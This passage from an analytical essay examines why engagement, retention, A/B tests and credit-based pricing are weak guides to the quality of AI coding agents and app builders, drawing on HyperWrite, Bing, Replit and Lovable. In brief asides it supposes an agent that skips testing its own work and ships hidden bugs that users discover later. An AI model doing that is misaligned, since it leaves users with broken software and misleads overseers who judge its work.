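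*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If *S* is negative, the reflective side foresees this and does not visit. The table gives four cases with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Net value per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

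Visits grow from five items to eight in both the second and third cases, but the person gains more than before in the second and less than half as much in the third. The company sees only the eight items, so it cannot tell the cases apart even if it wants to make people happy.

If the company keeps raising *p*, visits lengthen until *p* reaches five sixths, when they contain ten items and have no net value. If *p* rises any further, the user quits abruptly. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds whenever *p* is the only thing that changes, so the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net value.

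Retention provides some protection, because users who correctly estimate what a visit will be worth to them, and who can leave at no cost, stop returning to a service that makes them worse off. But retention does not change while the value of a visit falls from five to almost zero. Users who do not know about a fault may stay even when the true value is negative.

### When the user wants software and not a pastime

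The bicycle shop's owner wants customers to be able to book repairs. She would rather spend less time with the app builder, and she has a natural point at which to stop. In the model, *p* should therefore be close to zero, so her decision to come back should follow value more closely than a viewer's decision to watch another video. This strengthens the defenders' case, because impulsive use is probably less of a problem here than the evidence from social media suggests.

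Some faults also take time to appear. Suppose the shop has a 2% chance each month of a double booking that the owner notices, and half of the owners who notice one leave the platform. After one month, 1% of owners have left because of the fault. After a year, 21.5% have noticed a double booking (1 − 0.98¹²), and nearly 11% have left because of it. A large company could easily detect an 11-point difference in retention between a version of its agent that makes this mistake and one that does not, but it could not detect the mistake from publish rate.

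The result depends on owners noticing the fault and leaving because of it. Tracking retention for longer won't help if users never find out, as may happen with the stock summaries in DAPLab's journal app. If only one in ten owners who notice a double booking leaves, the 11-point difference shrinks to about two points.

People also leave because the software succeeded. Someone who needed a sign-up page for a single event has no reason to return afterward. Others move a successful project to another tool. DevTools Review's *AI App Builder vs AI Coding Tool (2026)* (2026) describes people commonly building a prototype in an app builder, then copying the code out and continuing in Cursor or Claude Code once the project needs proper tests or more complex logic. The company behind the app builder then counts the people with the most ambitious projects as lost customers.

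People may also return because an agent's work failed. Suppose two agents each build event pages for 1,000 people, and 20% of the people whose pages work return the next month with a new project. The first agent's pages all work, so 200 people return. The second agent's pages fail for 300 people, and 150 of them return for repairs. Of the 700 whose pages work, 140 return, which brings the total to 290. The worse agent therefore has a one-month retention rate of 29%, compared with 20% for the better one. Measuring retention over more months would correct this only if the people who needed repairs eventually left at a higher rate than those who did not.

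### Why people with live apps stay

In *Product & Engineering leader at Replit on churn & retention*, Asplund interviewed a former member of Replit's leadership, who said the best predictors of long-term retention were deployments (apps that users had put online), usage and storage. The interviewee called deployment "a proxy for value" because people deployed an app once it was useful to them.

The same interviewee gave another reason for the pattern. Once an app used Replit's storage or login system, it became hard to move, and Replit's typical customer would not know how to host it elsewhere. Sacra's *Deployment Drives Replit Retention* describes the result as habit and dependency, since leaving means rebuilding storage, logins and scheduled tasks as well as copying code.

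Three processes could produce the correlation. Deploying might make the app more useful, which gives its owner a reason to stay. It might make leaving harder. Or it might have no effect on retention, and the correlation might arise because people with a lasting need for their app are more likely both to deploy it and to stay. A hypothetical example with 1,000 users shows how strong the correlation can be in the last case.

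| | Deploy | Of these, stay | Do not deploy | Of these, stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting need (200 users) | 120 | 96 | 80 | 64 |
| No lasting need (800 users) | 40 | 4 | 760 | 76 |
| All users | 160 | 100 (62.5%) | 840 | 140 (16.7%) |

Whether or not they deploy, 80% of users with a lasting need stay, as do 10% of the others. Users who deploy are almost four times as likely to stay overall because a larger share of them have a lasting need. Persuading another hundred people to deploy would not make any of them stay longer.

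Analysts often try to solve this problem by comparing users who are alike in other respects, but the resulting estimates can be badly wrong. Goli and colleagues estimated the effect of ads on Pandora from ordinary listening records, without using the experiment. A simple comparison suggested that each additional ad per hour cut listening time by 3.5%, compared with 2.1% in the experiment. Adjusting for age, postcode and earlier listening raised the estimate to 6.3%, and a more elaborate method gave 11.5%. One likely reason is that people who listen for many hours use up the ads available for them, so heavy listening lowers the rate of ads, in addition to ads reducing listening. The records also suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, when in fact they increased them.

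Replit's interviewee gave no retention rates and described no experiment. The company could measure the effect of deployment by offering free hosting to a random selection of users with finished apps and comparing how many stay with and without it. The result would still reflect both the app's usefulness and the difficulty of leaving. To measure the difficulty on its own, Replit could offer a random group of owners a free transfer of their code, data and domain to another host, though a vendor has little commercial reason to run that test. If many of them accepted, they had stayed more because moving was difficult than because they were satisfied.

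The interview contains a rough comparison of this kind. Some customers who knew how to rent a cheap server and run the app themselves had less reason to use Replit's hosting, whereas the target customers "couldn't go elsewhere". This is only suggestive, because programmers differ from shop owners in other ways, including what they need from a host. Hosting is also valuable to an owner who cannot manage a server, so staying for it is weak evidence of the quality of the agent's code.

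### What it costs to leave

Suppose that another host would be worth *d* dollars a month more to the owner, that the owner expects to need the site for *n* more months, and that moving costs *s* dollars in money and effort. Moving pays only if

*nd* > *s*.

If a correct booking site elsewhere would be worth $20 a month more to a shop owner, and a freelancer charges $600 to move everything, switching is worthwhile only if the owner expects to need the site for more than 30 months. For a programmer who can do the work in an hour, at a cost of $60, the threshold is three months. Retention would therefore reflect the programmer's dissatisfaction with the fault but not the shop owner's.

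The problem is worse because the faults that retention is supposed to reveal tend to appear after leaving has become hard. Leaving is easy before the site goes online, but the double-booking fault can appear only afterwards. By then the site holds real bookings, customers know its address, and *s* is at its highest.

How hard it is to leave also depends on the company's own rules. According to DevTools Review, Lovable and v0 let users copy their code to GitHub on the free plan, while Base44 requires at least its $40 plan and Emergent at least its $20 plan. Two companies with equally good agents could have different retention because one makes it harder to take the code away. Copying the code also doesn't move the database.

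Economists can measure the value of a service without waiting for people to leave it. Collis's *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* reports an experiment that offered Facebook users real payments to give up the service for a month. Of the 53,166 people sampled in 13 countries, 19% valued a month of Facebook at less than $5, even though they all counted as users. An app builder could similarly offer owners money to take their sites offline for a week. Because each site would come back unchanged, the owner's price would reflect the site's value rather than the expense or effort of moving it. The price would still not account for faults the owner had not discovered.

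### Churn data from outside the companies

Churn is the share of customers who leave in a given period. As of December 2026, no independent figures appear to track how many of app builders' customers remain in each month after joining. Vendors' revenue figures are a poor substitute because growth hides churn. A company that loses 10% of its subscribers every month keeps about 28% of its original subscribers after a year (0.9¹²), but its total still rises as long as new subscribers outnumber those who leave.

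A useful study would separate people who cancelled because the software failed from those who had finished with it and those who moved a working app elsewhere. It would report programmers and non-programmers separately, because the difficulty of leaving differs so much between the two groups. It would also check whether the apps of those who stayed still worked.

Some customers are leaving for reasons unrelated to the quality of their software. PYMNTS's *The Vibe-Coding Boom Has Its First Casualties* (2026) reports in December that three app builders, Mocha, Anything and Rocket, are shutting down and that their customers must move their apps to avoid disruption. The closures create an unusual research opportunity because even customers who would have stayed out of inertia must now decide whether their app is worth moving. Owners who pay to move an app evidently value it at more than the cost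 of moving. If most owners let their apps disappear, retention was a poor guide to how much they valued them, although some may be unable to afford the move.

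## What an A/B test on payment or publishing can show

A company that updates its agent every few weeks cannot wait a year to see which version keeps more users, so it usually runs a short A/B test and compares how many users publish or pay. HyperWrite's test, published in June 2025, is the best one to examine because the counts are public. HyperWrite wanted a cheaper replacement for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its writing assistant.

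| Model | New users | Users who paid | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (in use) | 4,550 | 42 | 0.92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4,513 | 58 | 1.29% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4,557 | 45 | 0.99% |

HyperWrite concluded that neither new model was worse than the old one. The groups are almost equal in size, which is reassuring because a lopsided split is a sign of a fault in the assignment or the logging (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025, *Power Analysis is Essential*).

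### False alarms and misses

HyperWrite could have flagged an equally good model as worse, which is a false alarm, or passed a model that really was worse, which is a miss. The significance level is the rate of false alarms that a company accepts, usually 5%. Power is the chance that the test detects a real difference of a given size, usually set at 80%.

HyperWrite chose a 15% significance level and 60% power to detect a 30% drop in conversion. OpenAI's guide explains that traffic is expensive and that the startup valued speed over certainty. With the planned 3,378 users per group, the test would miss a real 30% drop four times in ten. HyperWrite ended up with about a third more users per group, which raised the power to about 68% and lowered the chance of missing such a drop to about one in three.

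Under the planned settings, a model that loses 30% of new subscribers passes the test 40% of the time, and a model as good as the old one fails 15% of the time. Misses are therefore more likely than false alarms, although a miss probably costs HyperWrite more. After a false alarm, the company keeps paying for the old model and keeps looking, but after a miss it loses 30% of its new subscribers until somebody notices. A pass is also weak evidence, because the equally good model is only about twice as likely to pass as the worse one.

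### A non-inferiority test in name only

OpenAI's guide calls HyperWrite's test a non-inferiority test, but the rule was to flag a model only if its conversion rate was significantly below the old model's. The published cut-offs were 32 payments for GPT-4.1 and 33 for GPT-4.1-mini, and a standard test with equal conversion rates as the null hypothesis gives the same numbers.

Under this rule, a model passes unless there is strong evidence against it, so too little data makes passing easier. GPT-4.1 would have passed with 33 payments, which would have put its conversion rate 21% below the old model's. In a test a tenth of the size, a new model with two payments would pass against an old model with four.

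A real non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the new model loses at least 30% of subscribers, and accepts the model only if the data make this implausible. If *p* is the old model's conversion rate, *q* the new one's, and *n* and *m* the numbers of users in the two groups, the test calculates

*z* = (*q* − 0.7*p*) / √[*q*(1 − *q*)/*m* + 0.49*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*].

*z* is the new model's lead over a rate 30% below the old model's, divided by the typical size of chance variation in that lead. At a 5% error rate, a model passes if *z* is above 1.645. For GPT-4.1, the lead is 0.639 percentage points and the chance variation is 0.195, so *z* is about 3.3. For GPT-4.1-mini, *z* is about 1.9. Both models pass, so HyperWrite's data support its decision better than its own rule did. With only 33 payments, GPT-4.1 would have had a *z* of 0.5 and failed.

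GPT-4.1-mini passes only because the margin is generous. If HyperWrite accepted a loss of at most 10%, GPT-4.1 would still pass (*z* = 2.2), but GPT-4.1-mini would fail (*z* = 0.8).

A company can calculate its margin from the money at stake. Suppose a subscriber is worth $100 to HyperWrite. At a conversion rate of 0.92%, each new user is worth 92 cents on average, and a 30% drop in conversion would cost 28 cents per new user. A model that might lose 30% of subscribers is therefore worth adopting only if it saves at least that much per new user.

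The data also do not show that GPT-4.1 is better at winning subscribers, although its conversion rate was 39% higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6% lower to about twice as high, and the usual two-sided test gives p = 0.10. A one-sided test for improvement gives p = 0.0495, just below the conventional 0.05 threshold, but switching to that test after seeing the results would be a mistake that the guide warns against.

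HyperWrite had also rejected several other models during months of searching. If a company tests five models that would each lose 30% of subscribers, and each has a 40% chance of passing, at least one will pass 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). GPT-4.1's non-inferiority result would still hold after a correction for many attempts, but GPT-4.1-mini's p-value of 0.027 would narrowly miss the stricter limit of 0.025 for two candidates.

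### How many users a stricter test needs

To detect a fall in conversion from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with 5% false alarms and 80% power, each group needs about

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

users. The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The false-alarm rate is one-sided because HyperWrite wanted to know only whether a model was worse.

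| Drop to detect | Starting rate | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% fewer payments | 0.92% | about 12,500 |
| 5% fewer payments | 0.92% | about 520,000 |
| 5% fewer published projects | 5% | about 92,000 |

HyperWrite had a little over a third of the users it needed for the first row and less than 1% of those it needed for the second. If a worse model had lost it one subscriber in twenty, it would have had no realistic chance of finding out. Publishing is easier to test because it is more common than payment. At a publish rate of about 5%, as at Replit, a test needs less than a fifth as many projects to detect the same relative drop as a payment test needs users.

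Kohavi and Linowski's team estimates from tens of thousands of tests that typical improvements are below 1%. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse*, Vermeer, Kohavi and colleagues (2026) ran eight tests of common web page changes, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. Even these tests were too small to measure effects on purchases or revenue, so the researchers had to use clicks and additions to the shopping cart.

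Replacing a model may well matter more than changing a button. *How to A/B Test AI Features*, a guide by the testing-software vendor GrowthBook, reports that an AI feature doubled the activation rate at the form builder Typeform. None of Typeform's roughly 50 other experiments that year came close. A coding company can expect to detect the rare large improvement by its effect on payment, but not the small losses that might accumulate over a year of routine updates.

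### When the model affects who sees the offer

HyperWrite showed its upgrade offer after a user had sent a set number of messages. The guide presents this as a way to standardise when people see the offer, but it standardises the message count and not the amount of work done. If a model needs more messages for the same job, more of its users reach the offer. The conversion rate is

share of users who reach the offer × share of those users who pay.

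Suppose that 20% of the old model's users reach the offer and 5% of them pay, for a conversion rate of 1.0%. The new model needs more corrections, so 30% of its users reach the offer, but they are less impressed and only 4% of them pay. The new model still wins the test, because its conversion rate is 1.2%, a fifth higher than the old model's.

This is an inference from the design of the test, and HyperWrite's figures do not show that it happened. People might also send more messages because a good model gives them more ideas. HyperWrite could check this, since the guide recommends recording when each user reaches the limit, but the guide gives no such counts for the three models.

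Comparing only the users who reached the offer would not solve the problem, because different kinds of people may reach it with each model. The company could instead show the offer to everyone at a fixed time, such as three days after sign-up. It should separately check how many messages a typical job takes.

App builders have a similar problem with credits. Lovable's free allowance is 30 credits. If one agent builds the bicycle shop's booking site for 25 credits and another needs 35 for the same site, only the second makes the owner pay or wait until next month to finish it, so a test on payment favours the second agent.

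### The Bing bug

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that a bug in an experiment on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave one group of users very poor search results. The poor results improved Bing's business metrics, raising distinct queries per user by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

Both measures increased because people who did not find what they wanted searched again and clicked on more advertisements, which were now more relevant than the results. Bing's executives had set query share and revenue per search as two of their main long-term goals. If they had judged the bug by short-term versions of those goals, they would have kept it.

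The team broke the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

The number of users isn't a useful metric in an experiment, because the design determines how many are in each group. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of queries per session should usually go down as search improves, since people find their answer sooner. It can also go down because they give up, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend reducing it only if users still complete their task.

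The remaining metric, sessions per user, became a key part of how Bing judges experiments. Bing reasoned that satisfied people come back with more questions. Revenue still counts, but it should not increase at the expense of sessions.

A later Bing experiment supports this choice. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bing deliberately made its results less relevant for some users. Those users put more effort into the same tasks and gradually came back less often. Because the decline in visits was gradual, a very short test could still have missed it.

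An app builder can break down its own activity in the same way:

messages per month = users × projects per user × messages per project.

Suppose agent A's users start an average of three projects a month and need 20 messages for each, or 60 messages a month. Agent B's users start an average of 2.5 projects and need 30 messages for each, or 75 a month. Agent B's users send 25% more messages and probably buy more credits, but they get less done with more effort.

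Sessions per user would be a poor metric for an app builder, because owners also come back to repair a broken app. Bing's team would have preferred to count tasks but had no good way to identify them. An app builder can count projects, although it should leave out those a user starts only because the last one got stuck. Even then, the bicycle shop's owner may need just one site, so the count would be a weak measure of how well the agent served people like her.

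Counts of this kind also need many users. Over 31 days, Bing's estimates of the change in sessions per user hardly became more precise, because differences between users grew about as fast as the additional data reduced the uncertainty. The remedy was to include more users each day. Projects per user could well behave the same way.

### Stopping when the result looks good

The usual significance calculation assumes that the company chose the sample size in advance. Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, gives an example with two identical versions and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. If the experimenter checks after every observation, up to 150, and stops at the first significant result, the real rate is 26.1%. Knowledge at Wharton's *what marketers are doing wrong in data analytics* reports that 57% of marketers check daily and stop once a test reaches 90% significance.

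A coding company could easily do the same if it released a new agent to half its users, checked the publish rate every morning and adopted the agent on the first day with a significant lead. Miller calculates that a team planning to check ten times should require a reported significance level of 1% to get a real one of 5%.

OpenAI's guide warns against checking results early and states that HyperWrite stopped its tests once they reached the required sample size. The groups in the published table are about 35% larger than that. Exceeding the target does no harm as long as nobody used the payment data to decide when to stop.

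The simplest way to avoid false alarms from repeated checking is to fix the sample size and wait until the test reaches it. The alternative is a method designed for constant checking. In *Always Valid Inference*, Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) developed p-values that hold the false-alarm rate at the chosen level no matter when the experimenter stops the test. A commercial testing platform has used them since January 2015. Adobe later released a similar service, described in *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023). These methods give wider confidence intervals for the same number of users, but they are worth using for guardrail metrics, because a test should be stopped early if the new agent is deleting customers' databases.

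### Why winning effects shrink

A small test can detect a small effect only when chance makes the effect look larger than it is. Suppose a new prompt raises the true publish rate from 5.0% to 5.1%, and a company tests it on 10,000 projects per group. The measured difference has to be about 0.6 percentage points to be statistically significant, so any significant gain will be at least six times the true one. Almost one in five significant results will wrongly show a decrease.

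Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. One published test with 919 visits found that rounding the corners of buttons increased clicks by 55%. Kohavi and Linowski's team repeated it on three websites with 1.9 to 2.8 million users each. The estimated increases were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant. In the wider project that Vermeer and colleagues describe, all eight effects were substantially smaller than previously claimed. Only two were significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction.

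Some winners have no real effect at all. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, calculate the share of winning results that are false as

*aπ* / [*aπ* + *w*(1 − *π*)],

where *π* is the share of ideas that have no effect, *a* is the chance that such an idea wins anyway, and *w* is the power. About 10% of ideas succeed at companies such as Netflix and Booking.com. With the usual settings, *a* is 2.5% and *w* is 80%, and 22% of the winners are false.

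HyperWrite's looser settings would be much riskier for finding improvements to an agent's prompt. Suppose a company used them to test 100 prompt changes, of which ten really help. It would find six of the ten, along with 13 or 14 that do nothing, so 69% of the changes it picked would be false positives. Lovable faces a version of this problem whenever it withholds guidance entries at random to decide which to keep. On average, the entries it keeps will look more useful than they are.

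A company can correct for the winner's curse by testing the winner again on new users and using only the second result to estimate the gain. If it can't run another test, it can adjust the first estimate using what it knows about similar changes. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that most changes to a product that a company has already optimised probably make no difference.

If HyperWrite knew from experience that a new model typically changes conversion by about 10% in either direction, it could weight that knowledge and the test result by their precision. GPT-4.1's observed 39% lead would then become an estimated gain of about 7%. Outsiders cannot make the same adjustment to the gains that Cursor and Lovable published, because they don't have the sample sizes.

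### Novelty and speed

Users may try something because it is new. Sigerson and colleagues recount that a new badge at Pinterest at first raised daily active users by 7%, but the effect later fell to 2.5%. An agent that shows an animated preview of the finished app might cause a similar burst of publishing.

HyperWrite largely avoided this problem by testing only new users, who had no earlier model to compare with. Its test therefore does not show how existing subscribers would react to the change. A company that tests existing users can drop the first few days of data, or run the test for several weeks and see whether the effect fades.

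But many apparent trends are only noise. In a three-week test of two identical versions, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for the final result, according to Kohavi and colleagues. As more data come in, the estimate drifts back towards zero, and a hopeful team may mistake this for users getting used to the new version.

The effects of a bad version can also last longer than the test. Three months after one bug at Bing, the affected group had still not fully recovered. If an app builder tested its next agent on a group whose apps the previous agent had just broken, the new agent's results would include the harm done by the old one. Reassigning users before each test spreads that harm evenly across the groups.

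GrowthBook notes that a faster, slightly less accurate model can raise conversion more than a slower one because people engage more when replies feel instant. The test measures the model's total effect correctly, but the company may wrongly credit the gain to better output. For example, an agent that stops testing its own work will finish sooner. Users will notice the shorter wait at once but may not discover the extra bugs until much later. Cursor's A/B test of its faster Composer has the same weakness.

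To separate speed from quality, a company could add a third group that gets the new agent, slowed to match the old one's response time. The difference in results between the old agent and the slowed one would then reflect the quality of the work, as far as users can judge it. HyperWrite's published results don't include such a group or the models' response times.

Delay can also make a version look better than it is. When Bing added code that slightly slowed its response to a click, recorded clicks went up even though users had not clicked more. Some browsers drop the message that reports a click if the user leaves the page too quickly, and the delay gave the message more time to arrive.

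### Predicting a year from two weeks

A surrogate outcome is an early measure used in place of a later one. An app builder might use activity in the first two weeks to predict whether a user will still subscribe after a year. It could fit a formula, called a surrogate index, to the records of earlier users and apply it to both groups in a new test. The difference between the two groups' average predictions estimates the long-term effect.

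*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 200 A/B tests of recommendation algorithms at Netflix to compare predictions of 63-day results, made from 14 days of data, with the actual results. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, about 79% of the actual results were not significant, so a method that never found any effect would have agreed with them about 79% of the time.

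The prediction identified 65% of the changes that were significantly beneficial after 63 days. Of the changes it recommended, 79% were significantly beneficial and none were significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues consider these errors acceptable because Netflix could run up to four times as many two-week tests in the same period.

Other companies' experience is also fairly encouraging. In a workshop summarised by Sigerson and colleagues, most of the 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. They also thought that the published literature overstates how often this happens because reversals make interesting stories. They found that an early reading of the long-term metric is often hard to beat as a predictor of the long-term effect.

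They also listed exceptions, including changes to content quality, pricing, and aggressive attempts to get money from game players. Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up advertisements at Amazon won A/B tests and stayed up for months until the company could show that they reduced long-term revenue. A coding agent's hidden failures are closer to these exceptions than to a typical change to Netflix's recommendations, because they affect the quality of what the user gets.

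*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind a surrogate index. The first, surrogacy, is that once the early measures are known, knowing which version a user had does not help predict the long-term outcome. The second, comparability, is that the relationship between early and late outcomes is the same in the old records as in the new test.

Hidden failures violate surrogacy. Suppose two agents build booking sites that look identical, but one agent's sites accept double bookings. Users of both agents behave the same way for two weeks, so the index predicts the same retention for both. In the earlier example, where half of the owners who noticed a double booking left, the faulty agent lost nearly 11% of its users within a year. The index would still predict no difference between the agents, even if the company added more users to the test.

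Comparability can fail when the agent improves. A user who sent few messages in the second week may usually have given up if the agent was an early one, but may have finished the site if the agent was better. A formula fitted to last year's records would then count the improvement as a loss.

The workshop's participants preferred surrogates learned from long experiments to those learned from ordinary records. Google learned its surrogates for ads this way, but few platforms have run enough long experiments to do the same. A coding company could at least add a measure of the fault itself to the index by testing a random sample of apps from both groups for problems such as double bookings. The prediction would then differ between the two agents within two weeks, if the company had thought to test for the fault and had long-term records showing how much such faults affect retention.

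## Costs that fall on users and third parties without entering the signal

Even a conversion signal free of noise and unaffected by speed or novelty would record only what a company's own users paid. Money that the bicycle shop's owner spends on failed repairs to the shop's app would count as income. The signal would not include harm to the shop's customers, because they have no account with the app builder.

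### Paying for the agent's mistakes

App builders mostly charge for work, whether or not it succeeds. According to Lovable's *Credits and usage*, the price of a request that changes a project depends on its complexity and the work completed. Sample prices range from 0.50 credits for turning a button grey to 2.00 credits for a landing page with images. If a user stops a request before it finishes, Lovable charges for the changes already made.

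When a build error appears in Lovable, the user can click "Try to fix". Each account gets ten free fixes, which also cover security findings, and each becomes available again 24 hours after use. Further fixes cost credits. Lovable's help page *What should I do if an issue does not resolve* describes the button as free without mentioning a limit, and reports that it resolves about 60% of simple issues. At that rate, ten simple errors would take about 17 attempts, so a user who hit all ten in one day would pay for about seven.

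The button appears only for errors that the platform detects. Double bookings cause no build error, so the owner would have to describe the problem in an ordinary request and pay for the repair. Lovable's *I lost credits because the AI produced an error* confirms that requests use credits even when the result is not what the user expected.

Replit charges by effort, with one charge for each completed request, and tells customers that "you only pay for the value you receive". But when an agent repairs its own bug, the customer pays again for something that should already have worked. Replit does not refund charges for AI use, on the grounds that it has already used the computing power, which is a reasonable account of its costs but not of the value the customer received.

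Suppose two agents each build a booking site for 6 credits. One site works, and the other needs four repairs at 1.2 credits each, Lovable's sample price for adding a login. In the table, a credit is worth $0.25, the rate at which Lovable converted old balances on its Pro plan, and the company's computing costs are assumed to be 60% of the price.

| | No repairs | Four repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Credits used | 6 | 10.8 |
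| Owner pays | $1.50 | $2.70 |
| Computing cost | $0.90 | $1.62 |
| Company's profit | $0.60 | $1.08 |

The worse agent earns 80% more. The conversion rate would not show this, because both owners count as paying users, and the worse agent would score higher on revenue per user.

Repairs can also use up the credits that keep a site online, because Lovable charges building and hosting to the same balance. If the owner of a booking site that uses Lovable's built-in backend spends all her credits on repairs and exhausts the monthly hosting grant, the site pauses until she gets more credits. In the conversion data, buying credits at that point would look like satisfaction with the product.

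### Users who leave and prices that are flat

Defenders of commercial signals can reply that users won't pay for repairs forever. In the example, the four repairs add 48 cents to profit, while a subscriber on a $25 plan adds $10 a month at the same margin. If the faults make more than about one owner in twenty cancel a month earlier, the company loses money on them. Lovable's finding that stuck users are more likely to leave suggests that this is a real danger.

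In a thread on Replit's user forum, *Where is the refund policy for bugs the agent creates*, one user describes paying to fix a bug that the agent had made, after three days of a blank white screen. Another had given up on the agent and was using Claude directly. Two complaints cannot show how common either experience is. The second user evidently knew how to work without Replit's agent, but a shop owner who doesn't know how may keep paying.

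A flat price reverses the incentive because the company bears the cost of every repair. Lovable's plan works like this until the monthly allowance runs out. At $0.25 a credit, $25 covers 100 credits, so a subscriber who needs only 60 pays the same with or without the four repairs, which would cost Lovable 72 cents in computing. Replit's Free Mode has a similar effect because it gives subscribers a free allowance that resets every five hours, within a weekly limit.

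But a flat price also rewards a company for doing too little. It could save money by ending repair attempts early, skipping tests or switching to a cheaper model, and the shop's owner would find any of these hard to detect.

### Credence goods

Economists have long studied this problem in markets for credence goods, such as car repair and medical care, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging. A coding agent working on a booking site undertreats it by leaving out the lock that stops two customers from reserving the same time slot, and overtreats it by rebuilding the whole calendar to fix one label. Overcharging means billing for more work than the agent did.

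Customers of coding agents often cannot tell which of these has happened. In another forum thread, *Strange bug with Agent following manual change*, a Replit user reports being charged $0.14 for a change they had made by hand. A reply suggests the charge was probably valid, but complains that customers are "having to take an awful lot on trust".

Human sellers exploit this kind of trust. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, review a study in which more than half of the repairs that garages made during undercover visits were unnecessary. In another, a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 28% recommended treatment. In undercover tests of Austrian computer repair shops, the fraud was mainly in the hours billed. This case is the closest parallel to effort-based pricing, because the customer sees the bill but not how much work the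 job required.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can remove the incentive to cheat under certain conditions. Customers must be similar, and must in effect be committed to the repair once the seller has made a diagnosis. One of two further conditions must also hold:

- Verifiability means that the buyer can check which treatment the seller provided. Prices then tend to settle where every treatment earns the seller the same profit, so there is no reason to sell the wrong one.
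- Liability means that the seller has to solve the problem. Prices then tend towards a single price for any treatment, so doing unnecessary work only adds to the seller's costs.

Lovable shows the file changes and credits used for each request, which lets a programmer verify much of the work. This verifiability is effective when the seller earns the same profit on every repair, but Lovable's pricing doesn't meet that condition. If its percentage margin is constant, it earns five times as much from a five-credit repair as from a one-credit repair. Neither Lovable nor Replit accepts general liability for a repair that fails.

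The theory also fits coding agents imperfectly. It assumes that the seller knows the right treatment, but an agent may try four wrong repairs because it has not found the cause. It also assumes that the buyer can see afterwards whether the problem is gone. If the failure is hidden, the owner cannot tell, so undertreatment is easier than in the standard model.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tests what happens when a language model is the expert seller. Each consumer has a small or a large problem with equal probability, and solving it is worth 10 to them. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both. Theory predicts that selfish sellers without liability will always use the cheap treatment and charge 3. On average, the consumer then gains 2 and the seller 1, for a total of 3, half of the 6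 they could share if every consumer got the right treatment.

When language models played both seller and buyer without a liability rule, no transaction succeeded, because the sellers set aggressive prices and the buyers did not trust them. In a version with human sellers and buyers, sellers could delegate their decisions to a model and choose its objective. If buyers could see the objective, sellers whose models aimed at the total benefit for both sides did much better than sellers whose models aimed only at the seller's own gain. The games lasted one round, so reputation could not matter. Still, the results give a company a commercial reason to publish what its agent is trained to maximise, provided customers can believe it.

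### Billing by the token

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows how charging by the token can go wrong even in a competitive market. A provider can split the same text into tokens in several ways. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, a dishonest provider could report four and charge twice as much, and the customer would see the same word.

Requiring the provider to reveal the model's token probabilities helps, because an implausible split of the text into tokens would then look suspicious. In tests with a small Llama model, a simple algorithm that reported only plausible splits could still overcharge by up to 11.2% under the loosest of three sampling settings and by 0.28% under the strictest. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that charging by the character is the only additive pricing that removes the incentive to misreport tokens.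 *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a statistical test for detecting misreported counts.

These remedies would not help the owner with four repairs, because the company reports that work honestly and she would still pay for all four if it charged by the character.

Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) study a closer case in *Test-Time Compute Games*, in which providers choose how much computation to spend on an answer. In their example, one provider can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% at a cost of $1. It charges 25% more than its costs, and users value each percentage point of accuracy at two cents.

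| | Less computation | More computation |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the answer | $1.40 | $1.80 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| User's gain | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Provider's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |

The only competitor offers users a gain of at most $0.38, so they stay with this provider in both cases. The provider therefore chooses more computation and quadruples its profit, while users' gain falls by half. How much competition limits the waste depends on how good the next-best option is. In experiments with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-based models, the loss of total value reached 19%.

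Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality, and the winner's payment depends on how much more value it offers than the runner-up. Using this auction for coding agents would require someone to measure quality, which is again the problem of building a good verifier.

None of this is evidence that Lovable or Replit deliberately makes its agent fail. Both do things that reduce their income from repairs. By default, Lovable pauses a long request at 20 credits and asks whether to continue, and Replit advises customers to plan before building to avoid rework. But a company that picks versions of its agent by revenue per user may unknowingly favour one that needs more repairs.

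### The customers of the published app

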